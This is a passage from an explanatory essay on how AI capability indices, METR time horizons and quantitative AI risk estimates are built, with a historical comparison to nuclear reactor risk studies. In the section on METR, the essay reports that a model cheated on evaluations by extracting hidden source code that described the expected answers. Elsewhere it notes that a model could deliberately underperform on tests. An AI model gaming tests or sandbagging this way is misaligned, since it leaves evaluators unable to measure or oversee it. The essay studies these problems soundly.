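Percentage differences between index values are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Astra's 166 is 11% higher than GPT-5's 150. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every value, the same evidence would give scores of 66 and 50, a difference of 32%.

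The relative size of two differences in score does not depend on the scale's zero or unit. Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, a gap 80% as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Rates of improvement can be compared in the same way. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before they answer) appeared. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. A different unit would change both rates but not the ratio between them.

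Even these comparisons depend on the shape of the curve. The formula treats the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to the step from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but it would space them differently, so the order is the safest thing to read from the index.

Epoch AI argues that a 10-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it warns that other things we care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 16-point gain would make the horizon about nine times as long.

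Small gaps are uncertain as well. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 has a value of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If the intervals for the newest models are about as wide, Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that Astra is more capable. Values can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data, because it estimates all of them together.

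### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its index. It chooses the tests, gives each a weight and adds up the weighted results. In version 4.3, it gave 30% of the weight to work done as an agent (using tools over many steps), 30% to general tasks, and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning.

The weights and tests change often. OpenAI used version 4.1.1 in its launch table for Astra, and within a week Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3. The same models scored as follows:

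| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Someone who compared Astra's 53 with the 60.9 GPT-5.6 Sol scored a few days earlier would conclude that OpenAI's new model was much worse than its old one. Astra's rank among these five models also changed, from fourth to a tie for first.

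Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, and two components account for about 4 of those 6 points. Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line and has a weight of 10%, so it contributes 1.9 points. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That adds another 2 points, although the component's weight is only 5%. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. A company that mainly cares about tasks of that kind could reasonably choose weights that put the older model ahead.

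There are good reasons to revise the index. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it. The firm also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided that the field was moving too fast to wait.

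Some revisions reset the scale, while others hardly change the results. VentureBeat reports that top models scored 73 before version 4.0 and 50 or below after it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that version 4.1.1 raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same. The firm's methodology page lists eight versions between January and October 2026, ending with version 5.0, which dropped four more tests.

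Frequent revision makes it hard to follow progress over time. When Raschka (2026) updated his gallery of AI model designs for version 5.0, 87 of its models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total on the new version. Epoch AI's method handles revision better. It can add a new benchmark and re-estimate every model's value without running old models on it, as long as enough models have results on both the old and new tests.

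### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses a unit that everybody knows. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means the time a person would need. METR (2026) uses an equation that closely resembles Epoch AI's:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The logarithm of h corresponds to capability and the logarithm of t to difficulty. When t equals h, the two logarithms are equal and p is 50%. Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the scores of AI models, while METR gets it from human working times.

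METR has about 230 tasks, each of which would take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the task families, tasks and attempts.

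The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, which gives t = h/4^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, because 4^(1/0.6) is about 10. The curve also predicts that the model will complete about 30% of tasks that take a person 48 hours.

Unlike an index point, an hour is a fixed unit with a true zero, so a horizon of 12 hours is twice as long as one of 6. But doubling the horizon doesn't make a model twice as capable. If it did, every doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined. The hours measure human labour, and a model may need far less time, so METR (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long an AI can work independently.

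Even the human times are uncertain, especially for the long tasks that matter most for the best models. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. About 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could take an ordinary expert two hours or several days.

### How modelling choices change the horizon

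In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

A model's headline score, its 50% time horizon, can fall when the model does better on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallow, so it stayed above 50% for longer tasks. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

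Other choices had effects of similar size:

- Different curve shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

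Most of these changes lower the estimates, so the published 50% horizons of the best models are probably somewhat too long. METR notes that reasonable alternatives generally give results within its confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide. The choice of tasks alone often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a more serious problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

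The horizon depends on what testers do with these attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, although all three describe the same test runs. That is more than four and a half doublings, which would correspond to about 23 index points by Epoch AI's rough conversion, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

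No treatment of cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure makes the score too low whenever the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the interval for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

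METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared, so the horizon contributed little. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

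### Is one dimension enough?

All three scales assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, their equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

The remaining errors have a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly general capability, and the second, which he calls "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

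The strong first dimension may not be an ability in the ordinary sense. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes to examine correlations between tests of different abilities. These correlations could also come from the computing power behind each model. The index uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A single total can hide the differences that matter most for practical decisions. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra is better at command-line work and Claude Fable 5.1 at long office projects. Differences within one model can be larger still. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0 on version 5.0, but Raschka calculates that it scores 40.6 on knowledge work and only 13.0 on science.

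One alternative is to rate every task on several scales, such as how much mathematics, background knowledge and planning it requires. Testers could then estimate a model's ability on each scale and use a new task's ratings to predict how the model would do on it. This would be more informative, but it requires far more data. The dataset in Ho and colleagues has only about seven scores per model. With several abilities to estimate, there would be only one or two scores for each, and the estimates would be mostly noise.

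As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. The cybersecurity index draws on many benchmarks that aren't in the general one. Separate indices matter to anyone who treats capability as a sign of danger, because Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field.

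### Trends and forecasts

The best argument for a common scale is that people will compare models and follow trends anyway, and without one they'll use individual benchmarks, which are worse for the purpose. Ho and colleagues tested how well various scores predict METR's time horizons. Their combined capability value accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data to test.

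A common scale also helps readers interpret gaps between companies. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the leading developers were probably only months apart. Readers could not learn this from a list of unrelated percentages. The trend also had some value for forecasting. Extrapolating it from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

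But a common scale inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues point out that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also treats each benchmark as one unit, however many questions it has, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice even if the answers stayed the same. Epoch AI adds that some developers optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which inflates those models' values, and suspects that this is more common among developers of openly available models.

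The choice of benchmarks could even create an apparent change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues find that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and METR's horizons seem to have accelerated in the same year. The acceleration may well be real, but the two results are not fully independent, because both scales use similar equations and similar kinds of tasks and can share the same error. If newer tests focus on the skills that reasoning models are good at, or separate strong models more sharply than older tests did, both series could bend upwards even if broader ability improved at a steady rate. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

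Long-range forecasts are even weaker. Ho and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continues, the best models will have a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval reflects uncertainty about the trend, but not about whether the scale still works for tasks that long, and the longest task in METR's suite takes a person less than 30 hours.

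## Can the risk from an AI model be stated as a number?

A time horizon or an index value describes what a model can do. To turn that into an amount of harm, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. These quantities can't be looked up, and the worst harms have hardly any precedents. Some researchers estimate them anyway and multiply the results, while others think this only makes guesses look like measurements.

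### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

One of the most detailed methods comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the modeling into six steps, which they developed by working on cyberattacks.

They begin by choosing scenarios. A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack, such as a criminal group that uses ransomware against small firms. Their lists allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. They keep a few plausible ones, mostly those with many past cases, and check that these cover the main ways AI could help an attacker.

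The second step breaks each scenario into a chain of events with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability of success depends on a series of stages, such as getting into a network, running malicious code there and reaching the valuable systems. If an attack needs five stages and each works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. An attacker who tries two independent routes to the same goal fails only if both fail. If the routes work 30% and 20% of the time, the attacker succeeds 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, of the time.

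It is hard to know how finely to divide the chain. Experts find small stages easier to estimate, and a small stage is more likely to match a benchmark. But the more specific the chain, the more real routes it leaves out. Two experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the same small stage, and then their combined estimate doesn't describe any attack that could happen.

In the third step, the researchers use historical rates, incident reports and case studies to estimate the risk without AI. The AI's contribution, called uplift, is the difference from this baseline. If criminals without AI would make 800 attempts a year, succeed in 4% of them and cause €100,000 of damage each time, the baseline is €3.2 million. If AI raises the total to €5 million, the uplift is €1.8 million. An outside expert reviews each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying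 three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although they tested only one reviewer.

The fourth step uses benchmarks to indicate what an AI model could contribute. The researchers match each factor with the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most. They then rank that benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard.

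Nobody has data on how a benchmark result changes a criminal's chance of success, so the fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. For example, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to develop a particular type of malware, given the hardest task that the model can reliably solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They then discuss one another's answers and estimate again.

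Finally, a computer combines all the estimates into a range for the annual loss. Anyone can then use a new AI model's benchmark results to estimate the damage in euros. But errors in those results carry over into the estimate. If the model has memorized the answers, the estimate will be too high. If testers fail to bring out its best performance, or the model deliberately does badly, the estimates for all the scenarios will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a fuller risk model, this last possibility would matter more than any other parameter.

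### How the uncertainties combine

The last step can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose experts give these estimates for one scenario, with attackers and attempts per attacker already multiplied together:

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss per success | €50,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Annual loss | €0.5 million | €5 million | €40 million |

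Multiplying the best guesses gives €5 million a year. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high values, gives two estimates that differ by a factor of 80, a range too wide to be much help.

But these extremes are very unlikely. Suppose the experts are 90% sure of each range, so each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value. If the factors are independent, the probability that all three do so is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the three, and repeating the process thousands of times. When the value drawn for one factor is high, the others are usually middling or low, which partly offsets it.

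The narrowing is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, the three ranges extend 0.69, 0.80 and 0.69 to either side of their midpoints. These add up to 2.19, a factor of about 9 in each direction, which gives the extremes of €0.5 million and €40 million. Independent errors instead combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.27, a factor of only about 3.6. If each quantity follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated losses therefore lie between about €1.3 million and €16 million.

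The simulated losses average about €6 million, more than the €5 million found by multiplying the best guesses, because a few very high draws pull the average up. When the uncertainty is lopsided like this, multiplying best guesses will usually underestimate the expected loss.

The narrower range depends on the factors being independent, and they may not be. An AI model that makes attacks more likely to succeed will probably attract more attackers too. If the three factors always rose and fell together, the 90% range would again be €0.5 million to €40 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, it would be about €0.7 million to €27 million. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. But they acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance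 of success and the number of attackers.

They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks with rare but enormous losses. In the example, 1,000 attempts and a 5% success rate mean 50 successful attacks a year. Suppose one success in 100,000 got out of control and cost €50 billion. That would happen about once in 2,000 years, but it would add €25 million to the expected annual loss, five times the central estimate. An expert picturing a typical attack could easily leave it out.

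### What the method found for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best AI models at the time (October 2025) completed 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so the results describe models much weaker than Astra.

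Human experts estimated the uplift in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds, with a range and a written reason for every estimate. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the role of five invented cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked through the answers for implausible ones.

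In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with current AI than without it. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with writing personal emails and researching victims. If AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the expected losses would be significantly higher still. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from a higher chance of success or greater damage.

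The two exceptions are state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated loss fell when the attackers had AI. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, they use a distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline loss from an attack is most likely €1 million but could be anything from €0.1 million to €10 million. Its mean is €2.35 million. If a simulated expert then estimates the loss with AI at €0.5 million to €1.5 million, also with €1 million as the most likely value, the mean is €1 million. The expected loss has fallen by more than half, although the most likely loss is the same. The language model often gave ranges that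 were too narrow and symmetrical in this way, so part of the apparent drop in risk has nothing to do with AI's effect on crime.

The ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, shows how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. In the study's own comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

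Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability, and another gave a value that was a third of the baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some took their disagreement into account and others hardly did.

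Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and reasonably present them as a starting point for other experts to correct. The finding that AI helps amateur phishers is plausible because we can see the reasons for it, but the size of the increase is based on five characters played by one language model.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Some researchers ask experts directly for the probability of a disaster, without modelling each stage. The largest study of this kind on biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

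The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities, or that society had adopted certain protections. The median expert answered as follows:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several virologist teams on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
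| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably the most useful result. Even a reader who distrusts all four numbers can learn from it that these experts think the protections are almost enough to cancel out the added risk.

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. These experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about the capability, which is much easier to forecast than an epidemic.

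The institute's next survey shows how much disagreement a median can leave out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Even the middle half of the answers ranged from one such outbreak in 100 years to one in 20,000.

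The results of the two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, but the median was still 0.3%. The second survey had different participants and a slightly different question, and some participants may not have known about the result. Still, a policymaker who had used the first survey to update their estimate would have reached a number five times as high as the one a similar group gave a few months later.

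The second survey also asked the forecasters to predict a result that could be checked. A nonprofit called Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, although the groups of forecasters were too small to be confident of the ranking.

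After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of this agreement may come from people moving towards the group. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones could do better.

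Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines the two approaches. He models one narrow danger, an epidemic caused deliberately by an individual or a very small group. His model starts with the number of people who have the necessary skills, then estimates the tiny share who would try and the deaths if the disease spread. He estimates that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%) if nobody took further precautions. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

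That is close agreement for this subject, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the reviewers filled in the same model after reading his report. Experts who build their own models can disagree widely. Righetti cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism, one by Matthew Bunn and one by John Mueller, that used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

### The case for a number

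Others can check a numerical prediction against what happens. Almost any outcome fits a developer's claim that its AI model "significantly" increases cybercrime, but if the developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, its risk model needs correcting. Murray and colleagues consider this feedback one of the main advantages of quantification. They propose registering some predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers, and comparing others with security companies' records.

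Breaking the number into factors also shows where people disagree. Suppose two experts both call a risk serious, but one expects many clumsy attacks and the other a few devastating ones. They should want different protections, but they may not notice this until each has to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed far more about quantities such as these than about the chance of success at each stage. Research on the number of attackers might therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another benchmark would.

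A number can also be compared with a limit. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses these examples to argue that AI companies and regulators should define risk thresholds, or limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept.

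They see three benefits. A company that sets its limit before it tests a model is less able to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit on harm also lets the company choose how to stay below it, whereas a rule requiring a particular safeguard may become outdated. And if the same limit applies to different dangers, a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

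A limit on risk needs to specify how sure the company has to be that the risk is below it. Suppose the limit in the invented example is €10 million a year. The central estimate of €5 million is well below that, but about 15% of the simulated losses are above it. The model therefore passes if the rule is about the central estimate and fails if the company has to be 95% sure. Better data would not settle which rule to use, because that is a choice about how cautious to be.

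Koessler and colleagues still don't want companies to base decisions on such numbers yet, because they consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A company might decide how much additional cybercrime it could accept, work out roughly which abilities would cause that much, and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. The estimate of harm would still help set the threshold, but no release would depend on its exact value.

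### The case against

The most serious harms have no base rates, meaning no record of how often such events happen under similar conditions. This is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Human extinction through AI has neither comparable cases nor an established theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, which their subtitle describes as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

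Forecasts of extinction vary widely, as one would expect on this view. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median estimate was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A government that weighs costs against benefits could reach opposite decisions depending on which group it asked.

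Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for rare events of this kind. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and so has a stake in the question. She argues that probabilistic forecasts complement scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they make people accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress.

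This works well for questions that resolve soon and often, but a good record on those may not carry over to disasters. The two estimates from the biological survey were 0.3% and 1.5% a year. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher one at the 95% level would take about 200 years without an epidemic. So numbers can be falsified for phishing losses, which occur all the time, but hardly for catastrophes.

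Breaking a catastrophe into stages helps somewhat. Nobody can wait 200 years to check a forecast of epidemics, but Active Site could check within months how many novices would complete the laboratory tasks. But the other stages matter too, and forecasting one stage accurately didn't lead people to a clearly different view of the overall risk. The 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

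A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide something. If the probability of a disaster is unknown, the claim that it is too small to justify regulation is as unsupported as the claim that it is large. A government that declines to write down a number still relies on a judgement about that probability when it decides. Someone who sides with Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as better defences against attacks that criminals already carry out. That seems right to me, but governments can't decide this way on expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

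Another problem is that the estimate leaves out unlisted scenarios. Murray and colleagues selected nine scenarios out of 560 combinations, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't produce a total risk. Their selection also favours attacks that have happened before, which they defend for a 12-month horizon because entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. Within each scenario, they leave out a term for routes nobody has thought of. A reader may still mistake a dollar figure for the total risk.

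Another problem is false precision. An estimate of 1.05% a year looks like a measurement, even when its range runs from 0.15% to 13%. Publishing the range helps, but the range depends on the same risk model as the estimate. In the invented example, assuming that the factors were independent cut the upper end from €40 million to €16 million without any new evidence about crime.

Koessler and colleagues point out that developers also have an incentive to underestimate risk. Suppose the company in the example may release its model only if the expected annual loss is below €2 million. It assumes 800 attempts instead of 1,000, a 3% chance of success instead of 5%, and a loss of €80,000 instead of €100,000. The expected loss is then €1.92 million, and the company can release the model. Each assumption is well within the experts' range, so a critic would struggle to prove any of them wrong. Publishing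 the assumptions at least lets outsiders see that all three lower the estimate, which they could not see if the company had only called the risk low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had much the same argument fifty years ago. No large commercial reactor in the United States had suffered a core meltdown, so nobody could calculate the rate of meltdowns from experience. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, instead divided accidents into chains of events. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced what could follow from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and estimated how often the pumps, valves and operators that should contain it would fail. After studying two reactors in detail, the team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

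The executive summary placed the risk from 100 reactors close to that from falling meteorites and far below that from fires, air crashes and dam failures. But the comparison counted only early deaths. It left out later deaths from cancer, which the study itself estimated would far outnumber the early deaths in a severe accident. The study also gave its probabilities as accurate to within a factor of five in either direction, which critics found hard to believe for events that had never happened.

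The Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found that the executive summary described the report poorly and was easy to misuse. Yet it considered the method sound and recommended that regulators use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

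About two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for very roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5%. A single accident can't refute the estimate, but it made a higher rate more likely. The study was better on the sources of the risk. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening.

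The method remained in use after the total was discredited. From 1988 the Commission asked operators to look for weak points in their own plants, and most used the method to do so. In 1990 it published a new study of five plants with much fuller ranges of uncertainty. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method more widely, as a complement to its older engineering rules. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which estimates of risk would inform decisions without determining them.

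Both sides of the present debate can find support in this history. The critics were right to criticize the total, its margin of error and the summary that most people read, but the engineers were right that the exercise would reveal dangers that nobody had ranked properly. In AI, too, an estimate of which safeguard would most reduce a risk deserves more trust than an estimate of the risk itself.

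But the nuclear industry had advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers could count how often a type of valve failed. AI developers have to account for attackers, who look for ways around safeguards and rarely publish their failures, so even the baseline risk without AI is uncertain. Reactors also stay in service for decades, which gave the Commission time to correct its risk models. AI developers replace their models within months, and a risk estimate tied to a benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of its tasks.

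## What do developers' risk levels tell a reader?

Large AI developers assign a new model to a named risk level such as "High" or "Critical", or describe the remaining danger in words such as "very low", rather than stating the risk in euros or lives. A reader can use such a label only if they know how the developer derived it from test results and what the developer does differently because of it.

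### From test results to a level at OpenAI

The label "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

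OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a result that could mean the model has reached a particular risk level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which can ask for deeper tests by experts. It may also ask outside experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to. The group weighs all the evidence, so crossing a threshold doesn't automatically settle the level. It also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

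OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it never intends to sell the model.

The path from results to level is easiest to follow in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, includes four tests of laboratory knowledge that a novice would need to make a known biological weapon:

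| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
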